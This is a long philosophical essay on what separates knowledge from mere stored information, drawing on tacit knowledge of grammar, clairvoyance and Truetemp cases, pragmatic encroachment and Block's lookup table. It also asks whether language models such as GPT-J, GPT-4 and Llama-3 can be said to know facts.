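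One mark of a knowing state is inferential connection, meaning that the state can combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. Suppose you believe that if English has a certain grammatical rule, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Suppose also that your brain uses this rule whenever you hear a sentence. You won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the state that stores the rule doesn't combine with your belief about him. If you *believed* that English had the rule, even wrongly, you would probably draw the conclusion. The stored rule can lead you to believe that one sentence is well formed and another isn't, but it can do little else.

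The other mark is access to consciousness. When people think about something they believe, they can usually tell that they believe it and say so. Nobody can find the rules of their own grammar this way, so linguists have to work them out from evidence.

Conscious access and inferential connection usually go together, but not always. A man who can't admit to himself that his business is failing may quietly move his savings out of it. He lacks conscious access to the belief, or at least to the fact that he holds it, yet it combines with his other beliefs and desires. Inferential connection seems to matter more for knowledge, since it explains how a piece of information can affect a new decision. It is also easier to look for in animals, which can't report what they are conscious of.

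### Being guided by a fact

In *How Knowledge Works* (1999), John Hyman builds this kind of use into the definition of knowledge. He argues that knowing a fact is an ability to be guided by it, which means being able to do, believe, want or doubt things with that fact as one's reason. The Ada who read a genuine notice took the detour because the bridge was closed, whereas the Ada who read last year's notice took the detour because she believed it was closed. The actual closure had no influence on the second Ada, so it wasn't her reason.

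Hyman's account covers both connections that distinguish Ada from her look-alikes. An agent can't be guided by a fact if its state has no link to the fact or if it can't use the state. The account also fits the sleeping Ada, since people keep their abilities while they sleep. A possible objection is that the account reverses the order of explanation. It seems natural to say that Ada can be guided by the closure because she knows about it, and if her knowledge explains the ability, the two can hardly be the same thing.

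Robert Stalnaker also treats knowledge as a capacity, roughly the capacity to make one's actions depend on the facts. This is less demanding than Hyman's version because it doesn't require the agent to act for reasons. The navigator has such a capacity within its narrow range. An agent may be able to use information for one sort of action but not another, which philosophers call fragmentation. For example, a chess player may choose a move because of some feature of the position but be unable to say what the feature is. On Stalnaker's approach, we can ask which of an agent's actions, if any, could depend on a given fact.

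### Where the belief came from

An agent may be able to use a belief for any purpose and still seem not to know it, because the belief came from a source unconnected to the rest of its thinking. Laurence BonJour described such a case in 1980. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, with no evidence for or against it. The belief is true, and his clairvoyance produced it.

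The belief is reliably linked to the fact, and Norman could use it however he liked. He could infer that the President is not in Washington, or go to New York in the hope of meeting him. But BonJour thinks that Norman is irrational to hold it. If Norman believes he has clairvoyant powers, he has no reason to believe that. If he doesn't believe it, he has no reason, from his own point of view, to hold the belief about the President.

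BonJour strengthens the argument by imagining a bet. Suppose Norman also believes that the Attorney-General is in Chicago, on ordinary evidence that is fairly good but not good enough for knowledge. He must stake a large sum, or even his life, on either this belief or his belief about the President. It is surely more reasonable to bet on the belief about the Attorney-General, although the belief about the President has the more reliable source. If a theory counts the belief about the President as knowledge, it therefore implies that it is sometimes more reasonable to act on something one doesn't know than on something one does.

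In Keith Lehrer's 1990 example, a surgeon implants a tiny thermometer and computer in the head of a man called Truetemp without telling him. The device causes accurate thoughts about the temperature, which Truetemp accepts without wondering where they come from. When he thinks it is 104 degrees, he is right, and he would have thought something else if the temperature had been different. Lehrer holds that Truetemp still doesn't know that it is 104 degrees.

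Both authors concluded that reliability is not enough and that the knower needs some grasp of why a belief is likely to be true. That would make it hard to credit dogs and small children with knowledge. John Greco replies that the process behind a belief need only belong to the agent's *cognitive character*, the stable set of abilities and habits through which the agent forms beliefs. A process belongs to it by working with the agent's other processes. A dog's eyesight does this, because the dog checks what it sees against what it smells and remembers, and goes closer when they conflict. Nothing else in Truetemp's mind helps produce or correct the thoughts his device delivers.

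Greco's proposal can also explain why time might make a difference. If Truetemp spent a year comparing his temperature thoughts with weather reports, and learned to discount them when he was near an oven, he would seem to know the temperature by the end of the year, although the device would work exactly as it did on the first day. It would be hard to say when he began to know. This is awkward for anyone who wants a sharp definition of knowledge, but the same difficulty arises when a person learns to read an X-ray.

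People's reactions to Truetemp are not very stable either. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported that readers were less willing to say he knows if they had just read a clear case of knowledge, and more willing after a clear case of its absence. A theory shouldn't be accepted or rejected on this example alone. The bet is better evidence that a belief's source matters, because most people would want to know how Norman got his belief before risking anything on it.

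### Knowing a grammar

A speaker's grasp of grammar is nearly the reverse of Norman's case. Its source is an integral part of the speaker, who acquired it in childhood and uses it every day, but can apply it to very little. English speakers understand that in "John is eager to please" John does the pleasing, and that in "John is easy to please" somebody else does. Few could state a rule that explains the difference. Chomsky argued in the 1960s that speakers have *tacit knowledge* of such rules. If he was right to call this knowledge, one can know something without being able to use it in general reasoning.

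The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that we could ever find out which rules a speaker tacitly follows. Many sets of rules fit everything a speaker says, and speakers can't tell us which set they follow. Evans suggested an answer. As Wright explains it, Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "is bald", which give a hundred sentences. We can describe what its speakers understand either with a list of the hundred sentences and their meanings, or with the meanings of the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Both descriptions assign the same meaning to every sentence, so speakers who fit one will fit the other.

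The descriptions differ in what they imply about the speaker's mind. Evans took the list to imply a hundred separate states, one for each sentence. The other description implies twenty, one for each word, and each state helps to explain how the speaker reacts to ten sentences. It would be favoured if speakers understood new sentences as soon as they had met the words in other sentences. Ten well-chosen sentences are enough to include every word. It would also be favoured if speakers who lost their understanding of a sentence through forgetting or injury tended to lose the others that contained one of its words.

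Martin Davies developed this idea in 1990 into three conditions for tacit knowledge in a network of simple connected units. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains them with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". *Semantic description* requires that we can describe the network's inputs and outputs as standing for something, as "the Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" do. *Causal systematicity*, the main condition, requires that the network's workings follow the pattern in these meanings, so that a single mechanism helps produce the answer to every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and another the answer to every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that has memorised each prompt separately fails this condition, however accurate it is. *Syntactic structure* requires that all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower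 share a physical feature that triggers the right mechanism, such as a particular pattern of activity in the input units.

An experimenter can test for causal systematicity by altering parts of the network. If one mechanism produces all the Eiffel Tower answers, altering it should change them all. If the network has instead memorised each prompt, altering the connection between one prompt and its answer should leave the other answers unchanged. Correct answers are therefore not enough to meet Davies's conditions, because two networks can give identical answers but differ in whether a single mechanism produces them.

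They don't require anything like the flexibility of the belief about poison. Evans himself denied that speakers *believe* the principles that describe their grasp of word meanings, and he used the rat to make the point. Someone who knows what a whole sentence means can use that knowledge to agree, lie or stay silent. But the state underlying their grasp of a single word seems to be useful only for forming beliefs about what sentences containing the word mean. Wright asks what desire the state combines with to produce these beliefs, and what else it would produce if the desire were different, but he finds no answer.

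Wright is not satisfied with Evans's own account of tacit knowledge either. If the aim is to describe how the speaker's mind works, we could keep the list of a hundred sentences and add that a single brain state helps explain the speaker's reactions to all ten sentences with a given name. We would not have to say that this state is about anybody. Evans made a similar objection about the rat, since in both cases a simpler description appears to account for everything.

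Waights Hickman argues in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding* that speakers' knowledge of semantic facts and principles is rationally accessible to them, against the assumption that it is cut off from reasoning. She calls this knowledge implicit rather than tacit. Her view is plausible for many words, since someone who understands "bald" can usually explain it and settle an argument about whether a man counts as bald. It is less plausible for whatever makes "eager" and "easy" work differently, which even linguists needed a theory to describe.

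### Simple animals

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* wander in search of food and then walk almost straight back to the nest. They track the direction and length of each leg and combine them into a single record of where home is. If an experimenter moves an ant as it sets off for home, the ant walks in the direction, and for about the distance, that would have taken it home from where it was picked up. The ant can also use such records to return to a place where it found food.

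An undisturbed ant's record is accurate and well linked to the position of the nest, but it has few uses. Nothing suggests that an ant could use it to mislead a rival or to warn another ant off. Evans would presumably say that talking about the ant's beliefs adds nothing to a description of its navigation. Hilary Kornblith, however, argues in *Knowledge and its Place in Nature* (2002) that knowledge is a natural phenomenon that students of animal behaviour investigate. On his view, animals need reliable ways of forming true beliefs to meet the demands of their environment, and the true beliefs these produce are knowledge. He doesn't require an animal to reflect on its beliefs.

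Kornblith still requires beliefs, and he thinks simple reflexes give no reason to attribute them. So he and Evans may disagree less about ants than about more flexible animals. Real rats are probably more flexible than the one in Evans's example. In some experiments, rats that have learned to press a lever for a particular food stop pressing it after that food is made unappealing, which suggests that what they learned about the lever combines with what they currently want.

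### Several states under one name

Some of this disagreement is about the word "know", since both sides can agree about what a speaker's grammar does and still differ over whether to call it knowledge. Chomsky came to think that little depended on the term, and offered "cognize" to anyone who objected to "know". But the examples also show that three properties can vary separately: how many ends a state can serve, whether it is reliably linked to the fact, and whether its source is ordinary or isolated. Norman's belief can serve many ends and is reliably linked to the fact, but its source is isolated. A speaker's grammar has an ordinary source but serves few ends. When Ada has read last year's notice, her belief serves many ends and comes from ordinary reading, but has no link to the fact.

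The choice of word matters because if we say that someone knows something, others will expect a good deal of them. If Ada knows that the bridge is closed, we expect her to act suitably when her plans change, even in ways nobody has thought of yet. We would often be wrong to expect the same of an ant, or of a speaker's state that stores a rule of grammar. It therefore seems sensible to call the states in these cases tacit, meaning that they guide performance in one domain, and to say without qualification that an agent knows something only if it could use the information more widely. People can still call both kinds "knowledge", as long as they don't treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

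A strict requirement on how widely an agent must be able to use information would leave hardly anyone with any knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes Crispin Sartwell's proposal that knowledge is simply true belief, provided that the belief belongs to a coherent system, and turns it into three requirements for a language model. To know a proposition p, the model must have high confidence in p compared with the alternatives, believe everything that follows from p, and believe nothing that implies that p is false.

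Fierro and colleagues illustrate the strict definition of knowledge with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, and the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. So by the strict definition, it doesn't know that they are. They also describe a looser definition, which counts only relevant consequences and requires the model to get them right only most of the time. By that definition, the model does know that platypuses are mammals.

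The looser definition is closer to the way we treat people. Many zoologists would say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally don't, and nobody believes everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic. We would still say that Ada knows the bridge is closed if she failed to realise that her colleague's bus also crosses it, but we would begin to wonder whether she knew if she never drew any conclusion from the closure.

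### Tacit knowledge in language models

Davies himself denied that networks of the usual kind could have tacit knowledge, because they do not meet the condition of syntactic structure. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with the context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no feature in common, nothing ensures that they will activate the same mechanism.

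Budding argues that Davies's condition is stricter than necessary. Language models turn each word into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. Words and phrases with similar meanings tend to be close together in this space. She proposes that closeness is enough, because it can lead the network to process similar inputs in similar ways even when their patterns are not identical.

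For causal systematicity, she relies on 2022 experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They altered a small part of the network so that it would give a new answer to one prompt, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model then usually gave the new answer to rephrased versions of the prompt, while its answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. This is roughly what one would expect if a single mechanism produces all the answers about the tower's location.

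Budding describes this evidence as preliminary. The edits didn't always carry over to rephrased prompts, and they sometimes affected unrelated ones. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where the original method had located the fact. This weakens the argument, because an edit that works almost anywhere may be overriding the mechanism that normally produces the answer instead of altering it. The experiments show that researchers can create a common cause for a group of answers, but they are weaker evidence that the model had one before the edits.

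Even if Budding is right, her conclusion is about tacit knowledge, and she deliberately leaves open whether language models have any stronger kind. But one of her examples suggests more than tacit knowledge. After a model was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it generated a statement that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. No rephrasing of the edited sentence mentions the Brandenburg Gate, so the model seems to have combined the new location with what it had already stored about Berlin. This is a small instance of Stich's inferential connection, though one answer can't show how common such combinations are.

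Language models also make it hard to say what counts as one domain. A speaker's grammar serves only language, which is a small part of what a person does. A language model produces only text, but it can use text to advise a driver, plan a delivery or write a fictional character's lie. If one stored record of the closure affected all of these appropriately, it would be odd to call the record narrow merely because every result was in words. But in all three cases the person who typed the request supplies the aim, and Evans's test concerns the agent's own desires.

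### Instrumental knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) grant language models *instrumental knowledge*, which is defined by its results. A model has this knowledge if it gives sufficiently successful answers to a suitably wide range of prompts, where success means that the answers are often relevant and approximately true. They contrast this with the *worldly knowledge* of people, who draw on an inner model of objects, places and other people. For example, a person can work out from how things move and fall that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball.

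When they put this question to GPT-4 ten times in 2023, it answered correctly every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it said eight times out of ten that balancing the cube on the sphere is easier. They suggest that it may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones. The result is about one old model, but it illustrates the distinction. A person who understood the first question by picturing the objects would be unlikely to be misled by the change of words.

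By its definition alone, instrumental knowledge seems to be no more than reliable performance. A table that listed a good answer to every prompt would have it, and so would a network that had memorised each answer separately. Instrumental belief, defined in the same way, would also describe only how well the system's answers turn out. But Yildirim and Paul also suggest where the success comes from. To predict the next word well, a model may have to identify the task the text sets, such as summarising or translating, and use this to guide its predictions. If a model does this, it has an inner structure that explains its success across many prompts, which is close to what Davies requires. This hypothesis is about mechanism, so it needs evidence beyond the model's performance.

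Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject the whole proposal. A map does not know the way home, they write, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic, because both are tools and any knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. They regard language models as tools of the same kind, with no tasks of their own. They also object to the term "instrumental", which psychologists already use for what animals and people learn about the results of their own actions. That is nearly the opposite of learning to predict what comes next. Someone who sees lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red in a regular order can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them, or what would change the sequence.

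The point about terminology is fair, and the traffic light example shows that prediction is possible without causal understanding, though not that the two never occur together. Developers train language models on text that includes reports of what happened when people intervened in things, and later training rewards a model according to the results of its own outputs. Tests could help to settle whether this gives a model any grasp of causes.

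A language model run as an agent, a program that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, can use a stored fact to choose a step, whereas a map does nothing with its contents. Goddu and colleagues could accept this and still deny that the goal is the model's own. If Evans is right that beliefs need desires to work with, whether the stored fact counts as a belief depends largely on whether a goal supplied in a prompt can serve as a desire. There is some reason to think it can. An employee who books a hotel for her manager uses her knowledge of the city to carry out someone else's wishes, and it is still knowledge. But she does the job because she also has wishes of her own, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything comparable.

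Looking inside a model will probably not resolve this by itself. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods which match parts of a network with beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile, and that researchers need to study behaviour as well. Evans's argument suggests the same. He holds that a state is a belief because of how it would combine with other states in a range of situations, and examining the state alone would not reveal that.

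### What philosophers and computer scientists thought in 2024

Fierro and colleagues also asked researchers for their opinions. Of their 105 respondents, 50.4% (about 53) described themselves as philosophers, 36.2% (about 38) as computer scientists and 2.3% as both, while 10.5% were neither. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, but the question didn't separate animals from machines. The two groups differed more on language models, and the remaining respondents were undecided or found the question unclear.

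| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they know things in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

Among the computer scientists, the three-point gap between "yes" and "no" on the first question amounts to about one person. The difference between the professions is much larger. The answers are about the models of 2024, and opinions may have changed since, particularly on the first question. Researchers still treat the matter as open. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists an Oxford project called AI-KNOW, under the European Research Council's 2025 call, that will study whether AI systems are genuine knowers or only sophisticated instruments.

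Respondents also rated five definitions of knowledge. The most popular overall was that knowledge is belief arising from intellectual virtue, meaning roughly that the believer reaches the truth by aiming at it. Among the philosophers, 62% agreed with it, as did 57% of the computer scientists. For justified true belief, the figures were 47% and 57%. The groups differed on true belief without justification, which 52% of the computer scientists accepted and 49% of the philosophers rejected. Sixty per cent of the philosophers rejected defining knowledge as belief that helps one to make correct predictions, though Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their wording put some people off.

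The survey provides little evidence of whether these researchers think knowledge requires integration. Sartwell's version of the true-belief definition requires it, because a belief must fit into a system of related beliefs, but Fierro and colleagues left out what this implies to keep the survey short. The philosophers who rejected "true belief" may have been thinking of lucky guesses, which Sartwell doesn't count as beliefs.

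## Why a knower acts roughly rationally, and not by accident

Even if Ada can combine what she read about the bridge with any of her desires, she could still combine them badly. If she said that the bridge was closed but drove up to the barriers every morning when she was in a hurry, we would start to doubt that she knew. When we say that someone knows something, we expect her to choose sensibly given what she knows, at least most of the time. Why should knowledge lead people to act sensibly, and when does sensible action come from knowledge instead of luck?

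### Choices that suit a fact

Decision theory compares options by their *expected value*, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. An agent acts suitably given p if she chooses the option that has the highest expected value assuming p is true. The values depend on what she wants, and the probabilities depend on her other information.

Suppose that Ada's drive to work over the bridge takes 20 minutes when the bridge is open and 50 when it is closed, because she then has to queue and turn round. The tunnel takes 30 minutes either way, and she only wants to arrive early. If there is a 10% chance of closure, the bridge is the better choice, because it takes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23 minutes on average. Once she knows that the bridge is closed, the tunnel is better. If she instead wants to photograph the closed bridge, the road to the bridge is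 better, because the tunnel doesn't take her there.

Taking the tunnel to work doesn't show that Ada is certain of the closure. The tunnel is the better choice whenever the chance of closure is above one in three, so a driver who only suspected a closure might take it too. An observer could learn more from her choice if the tunnel were slower. If it took 48 minutes, it would be worth taking only if the chance of closure was above 93%.

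Some choices reveal nothing about what a person knows. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, call a choice *p-dependent* if the best option given p differs from the best option given not-p. If the tunnel took 15 minutes, Ada would take it whether or not the bridge was closed, so her choice would not depend on the closure.

An agent's *fit* with p is the share of p-dependent problems in which the agent chooses suitably given p. We use this measure to compare the arguments below, and it doesn't come from the literature. High fit is unlikely to be a coincidence, since someone who chose by tossing a coin would get ten two-way choices all right only once in 1,024 times, and at least nine right about 1% of the time.

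The score depends on which problems are chosen, though. The navigator's choices fit the closure nearly perfectly if every problem is about the quickest route, but much less well if some are about photographs or misleading a rival. The observer also has to settle what the agent wants before looking at its choices. Otherwise any ten turns will look suitable, since a driver might always have wanted something that made each turn right.

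### Being rational to rely on what one knows

Fit measures what Ada does, while Fantl and McGrath (2007), in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, discuss what it is rational for her to do. Their principle is that if someone knows that p, it is rational for them to act as if p. In terms of expected value, the option that is best assuming p must also be best for them in fact. When Ada thinks there is only a 10% chance that the bridge is closed, the tunnel is best assuming it is closed, but the bridge is best in fact. The principle therefore implies that she doesn't know the bridge is closed, which is clearly right.

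Fantl and McGrath's main evidence is the way people defend and criticise actions. Someone who drives home on the night before Thanksgiving without stopping to buy yams may defend this to his spouse by saying, "I know we have them at home." Sue misses work on a very hot day to check that her father has turned on his air conditioner, and he tells her that she knew he would. She could reply that she hadn't been sure, but this would only explain what she did, not defend it. A better defence would be that he sometimes forgets, which would mean that she wasn't in a position to know. They conclude that his criticism relies on what she was in a position to know rather than on how confident she was.

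They also give a short argument for the principle. Suppose Ada knows that the bridge is closed, and knows that if it is closed, the tunnel is her best option. She can then work out, and so know, that the tunnel is her best option. If she knows that, it is surely rational for her to choose it.

The principle has the surprising consequence that a person can lose knowledge when the stakes rise, even if her evidence stays the same. Suppose Ada's evidence makes it 99.9% probable that the bridge is closed. Somebody offers her a bet in which she wins £1 if it is closed and loses her £300,000 house if it is open. On the assumption that the bridge is closed, she should accept, because she is sure to win £1. But given her evidence, the bet's expected value is 0.999 × £1 − 0.001 × £300,000, or about −£299, so she should refuse. By the principle, she doesn't know that the bridge is closed while the offer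 stands, even if she knew it a minute earlier.

Fantl and McGrath accept this result and argue that what a person has at stake can affect what she knows, a view called *pragmatic encroachment*. Anyone who rejects this view has to either reject their principle or say that knowledge requires the best possible justification, which would mean that people know very little.

Hawthorne and Stanley agree that knowledge and rational action are closely connected, but think that Fantl and McGrath explain the connection backwards. The fact that Ada doesn't know that the bridge is closed seems to explain why she shouldn't take the bet, not the other way round. Hawthorne and Stanley prefer a framework in which anything a person knows has a probability of 1 for her. In that framework, if Ada still knew about the closure after hearing the offer, it would be rational for her to accept.

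Hawthorne and Stanley also argue that Fantl and McGrath's approach makes it hard to combine pieces of knowledge. Suppose you would gain £19 by doing something, but two laws may be in force, each with a £10 fine for doing it. You are 90% confident that each law is in force and 80% confident that both are. The expected fines are £18, so you should go ahead. If you assume that one particular law is in force, they rise to about £18.89, and you should still go ahead. If you assume that both are, they rise to £20, and you shouldn't. You could pass Fantl and McGrath's test for knowing that each law is in force but fail it for knowing that both are. The £19 figure is invented, but Hawthorne and Stanley point out that values with this effect are easy to find.

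A further objection is that someone can do the right thing for a bad reason. Suppose a doctor performs a dangerous operation on the grounds that the patient will survive. The operation is worth the risk, but the doctor doesn't know that the patient will survive and shouldn't have relied on it. Hawthorne and Stanley therefore propose that, in a p-dependent choice, people may properly base what they do on p if and only if they know that p.

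Gao (2016), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, gives counterexamples to both halves of this principle. Most of them show people relying sensibly on things they don't know. Mary uses Newton's laws to calculate the fuel for a trip to the Moon and back because they are quick and accurate enough, though she believes they are false. Another person calculates that it is worth living as if God exists, and goes to church without believing. A third drinks her coffee even though a sceptic has just persuaded her that she doesn't know there is a cup of coffee in her hand.

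None of these cases threatens Fantl and McGrath's principle, which is about what is rational for someone who knows and doesn't imply that only a knower can act rationally. The cases do make it difficult to infer knowledge from fit. Mary's calculations fit Newton's laws perfectly, but she neither knows nor believes those laws.

Gao calls the attitude she describes *acceptance* and points out that, unlike belief, it changes with the task. In an example she adapts from Michael Bratman, a visitor to Rome takes it for granted that it won't rain because this makes the day easier to plan, and so leaves the umbrella at the hotel. The visitor wouldn't rely on that assumption when deciding what odds to take in a bet on the weather. An observer who varied the task could therefore distinguish acceptance from belief, even if both led to the same choice about the umbrella.

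Only one of Gao's cases suggests that knowing something may not be enough to make relying on it appropriate. In this case, we suppose that Mary knows general relativity is true, but she now has only twenty seconds to enter a rough estimate of the fuel. Calculating with relativity would be unreasonable because she would run out of time. This is a problem for Hawthorne and Stanley if treating a theory as a reason means using it in one's reasoning, as Gao takes it to. But it seems to leave Fantl and McGrath's principle intact. If relativity is true, the best way to spend the twenty seconds is still to use Newton's laws, so using them counts as acting as if relativity is true.

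### How rational a knower has to be

None of this guarantees that Ada will choose suitably, since people don't always do what is rational for them. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) asks how rational a creature has to be to have beliefs and desires at all. He starts with a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find out where an opponent has hidden a photograph. Watson throws a smoke bomb into the room and shouts "fire", and Holmes watches the opponent run to the hiding place. This is easy to predict only because we assume that the opponent will act appropriately on a desire to keep the photograph and a belief that fire would destroy it.

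Cherniak argues that this assumption can be too weak or too strong. At the weak extreme, people count as believing whatever they would agree to, whatever else they do. A believer could then draw no conclusions and never act on any belief, so saying that Holmes's opponent believed there was a fire would give us no reason to expect the opponent to run.

At the other extreme, we could require believers to do everything their beliefs and desires make appropriate. Nobody could meet this requirement, because memory and time are limited, even for a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy. The requirement would also mean that someone who was occasionally forgetful or careless had no beliefs.

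Cherniak therefore requires an agent with certain beliefs and desires to attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that would tend to satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. The agent must also avoid attempting too many inappropriate actions. Otherwise, a creature that behaved at random would qualify as having any set of beliefs, because it would eventually do some of the things appropriate to them. Cherniak gives no figure, but in two-way choices, where random behaviour gives a fit of about a half, his conditions roughly require a fit clearly above a half, though not necessarily a perfect one.

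A believer must also draw some of the conclusions that would be useful to her. Suppose a woman who lives below a dam is said to believe that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. If she never put the two together, even when her life depended on it, those supposed beliefs could not lead her to flee. But she need not draw every conclusion, since some valid ones, such as "it is raining and it is raining", would be useless to her.

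This partly explains why a knower acts roughly rationally. If knowing something involves believing it, and a creature has beliefs only if it acts on them appropriately much of the time, then a knower must do so too. So must someone whose beliefs are false, or true only by luck. Cherniak's conditions therefore explain why Ada acts sensibly on her belief about the bridge, but they do not distinguish the case of the genuine notice from the case of last year's.

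Daniel Dennett suggests starting from perfect rationality and lowering our expectations as circumstances require. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, objects that we have no method for deciding how far to lower them. If people were perfectly rational, students who wanted to give true answers should do very well in a first-year logic exam, and anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem. A single scale of ability will not solve the problem, because a logician may prove a difficult theorem and then struggle with an easier consequence of it.

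Jago's objection also affects the measure of fit. If Ada had to compare seven routes with different tolls and speed limits, she might choose badly even if she knew that the bridge was closed. To test whether she knows, we need problems that are easy enough for her to solve if she has the information. Even then, she will sometimes get one wrong because she is tired or distracted.

### Skill and luck in action

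An action can be suitable by luck, much as a belief can be true by luck. Morton, in *accomplishing accomplishment*, compares two ways of sinking a ten-foot putt at dusk on a badly cut lawn. A skilled golfer may do it by judging the distance and adjusting the swing to the grass, or may be lucky, and the two can feel the same to the player. Similarly, someone who walks a straight line after a few drinks may have kept his balance, or may have happened to wobble in the right direction at the right moment.

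When we say that something is no accident, we have to specify whether we mean the truth of a belief or the suitability of an action. If Ada read last year's notice, her belief that the bridge is closed is true by luck. It is no accident that her route suits her belief, but it is partly an accident that it suits the actual state of the bridge. The chance driver has no belief about the bridge, so the suitability of his route is entirely accidental. Ada could also know that the bridge is closed but set off for it out of habit, miss her turning and end up in the tunnel. Her route would then be suitable, but not because of what she knows.

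It isn't enough for the agent's mental state to cause the result, either. In another of Morton's examples, an assassin who is trying to get within range sneezes, and the victim catches flu and dies. The assassin's plan helped cause the death he wanted, but he did not assassinate anybody. Success is an accomplishment only if it comes from the person's abilities in the right way, and the right way is as hard to specify for action as for belief.

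### What explains good fit

If Ada chooses suitably in ten different problems about the bridge, the most direct explanation is that an inner state records that the bridge is closed and helps to cause all ten choices. Without this common cause, we would need ten separate explanations or a remarkable coincidence. The explanation also predicts that if a colleague convinces Ada that the bridge has reopened, her choices should change together, including in problems she has never faced.

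This doesn't tell us how she came to have a state that does the job so well. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske look to the state's history. On views of this kind, a state represents something because evolution or learning selected it for responding to that thing. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) gives the example of toads, which have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states caught more flies, which helps to explain why toads have them now. Ada's ability to learn from notices has a history too, since she has read many and seen when they were right.

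A history of selection also makes it possible for a representation to be wrong. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) discusses a frog whose brain reacts to flies and occasionally to bees. If the reaction represented whatever caused it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. But if selection gave the reaction the function of detecting flies, reacting to a bee is a mistake.

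The usual objection to historical accounts is Swampman, Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment. Lightning destroys Davidson as he stands in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy goes home and greets his friends. Davidson himself said that it couldn't recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and couldn't mean anything by its words, because it had never learned them. Many philosophers find this hard to believe of something that would behave exactly as he did.

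Suppose lightning created a copy of Ada by the river on Tuesday morning. She would make the same choices as Ada, and they would fit the bridge's closure just as well. Her inner state would explain this fit, but no history of selection could. Yet she would not know that the bridge was closed, because the lightning would have produced the same state if the bridge had been open. Swampman is therefore a stronger objection to a historical account of belief than to a historical account of knowledge.

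The objection gets stronger if the copy walks up to the barriers and looks at them. Her state now depends on the closure in the ordinary way, and it seems stubborn to say she still doesn't know because her eyes did not evolve. On an account based on learning, she could acquire knowledge after a while, but on one based only on evolution, she could not.

Davidson, Dennett and David Lewis suggest, in different ways, that the connection between having beliefs and acting rationally is closer than cause and effect. This approach is called *interpretationism*. In Dennett's version, we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, anything we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires. Lewis was more interested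 in inner causes and thought of beliefs and desires as inner states with typical causes and effects, but he held that we should assign their contents so that the person's conduct comes out as broadly rational.

The computer scientist Allen Newell made a related proposal about machines in 1982. An engineer can describe a computer by its circuits or its program. Newell added a more abstract description, the *knowledge level*, which includes only the system's goals, its possible actions and what it knows. A single rule then predicts its behaviour: if the system knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. On this view, knowledge is whatever we must ascribe to the system for the rule to predict its behaviour. Newell recognised that such predictions are often incomplete, since the rule may not determine which of several actions the system will choose.

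For an interpretationist, asking why believers act roughly rationally is a little like asking why chess players mostly make legal moves, since someone who mostly didn't would not be playing chess. This explains why belief and good fit go together, but not what makes Ada choose suitably on a particular morning. For that we need an inner cause, and a history to explain how she came to have it. The three approaches conflict only when supporters of one claim that it is all there is to having beliefs.

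### A lookup table and a remotely controlled body

Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment tests such claims. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length in a table. When someone types a message, the machine looks up the conversation so far and gives the stored reply. A similar table for Ada's choices would list the suitable option for every combination of facts and desires. Its choices would always fit the facts and desires, but few people would say that the table knew anything about the bridge.

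The table does contain a cause for each choice, since telling the machine about the closure affects which entry it looks up. But no part of the machine records the closure and combines with another part that records a desire. If a technician changed the entry for a closed bridge and a driver in a hurry, the entry for a photographer would stay the same. So the table doesn't qualify if the causal explanation requires one state to help produce many choices.

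Requiring a history of selection doesn't clearly rule out the machine as a knower. The programmers wrote each entry because it was suitable, so it is no accident that the machine chooses well. The natural explanation of its success relies on what the programmers knew. This suggests that non-accidental success isn't enough for knowledge, because the knowledge behind it may belong to somebody else.

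An interpretationist who looks only at behaviour has to credit the machine with beliefs. They could reply that nobody could build it. A table for problems with ten yes-or-no features needs 1,024 entries, but one for problems with a hundred needs about 10³⁰. Block could answer that his machine is still possible in principle, and that a definition of belief should give the right result for it.

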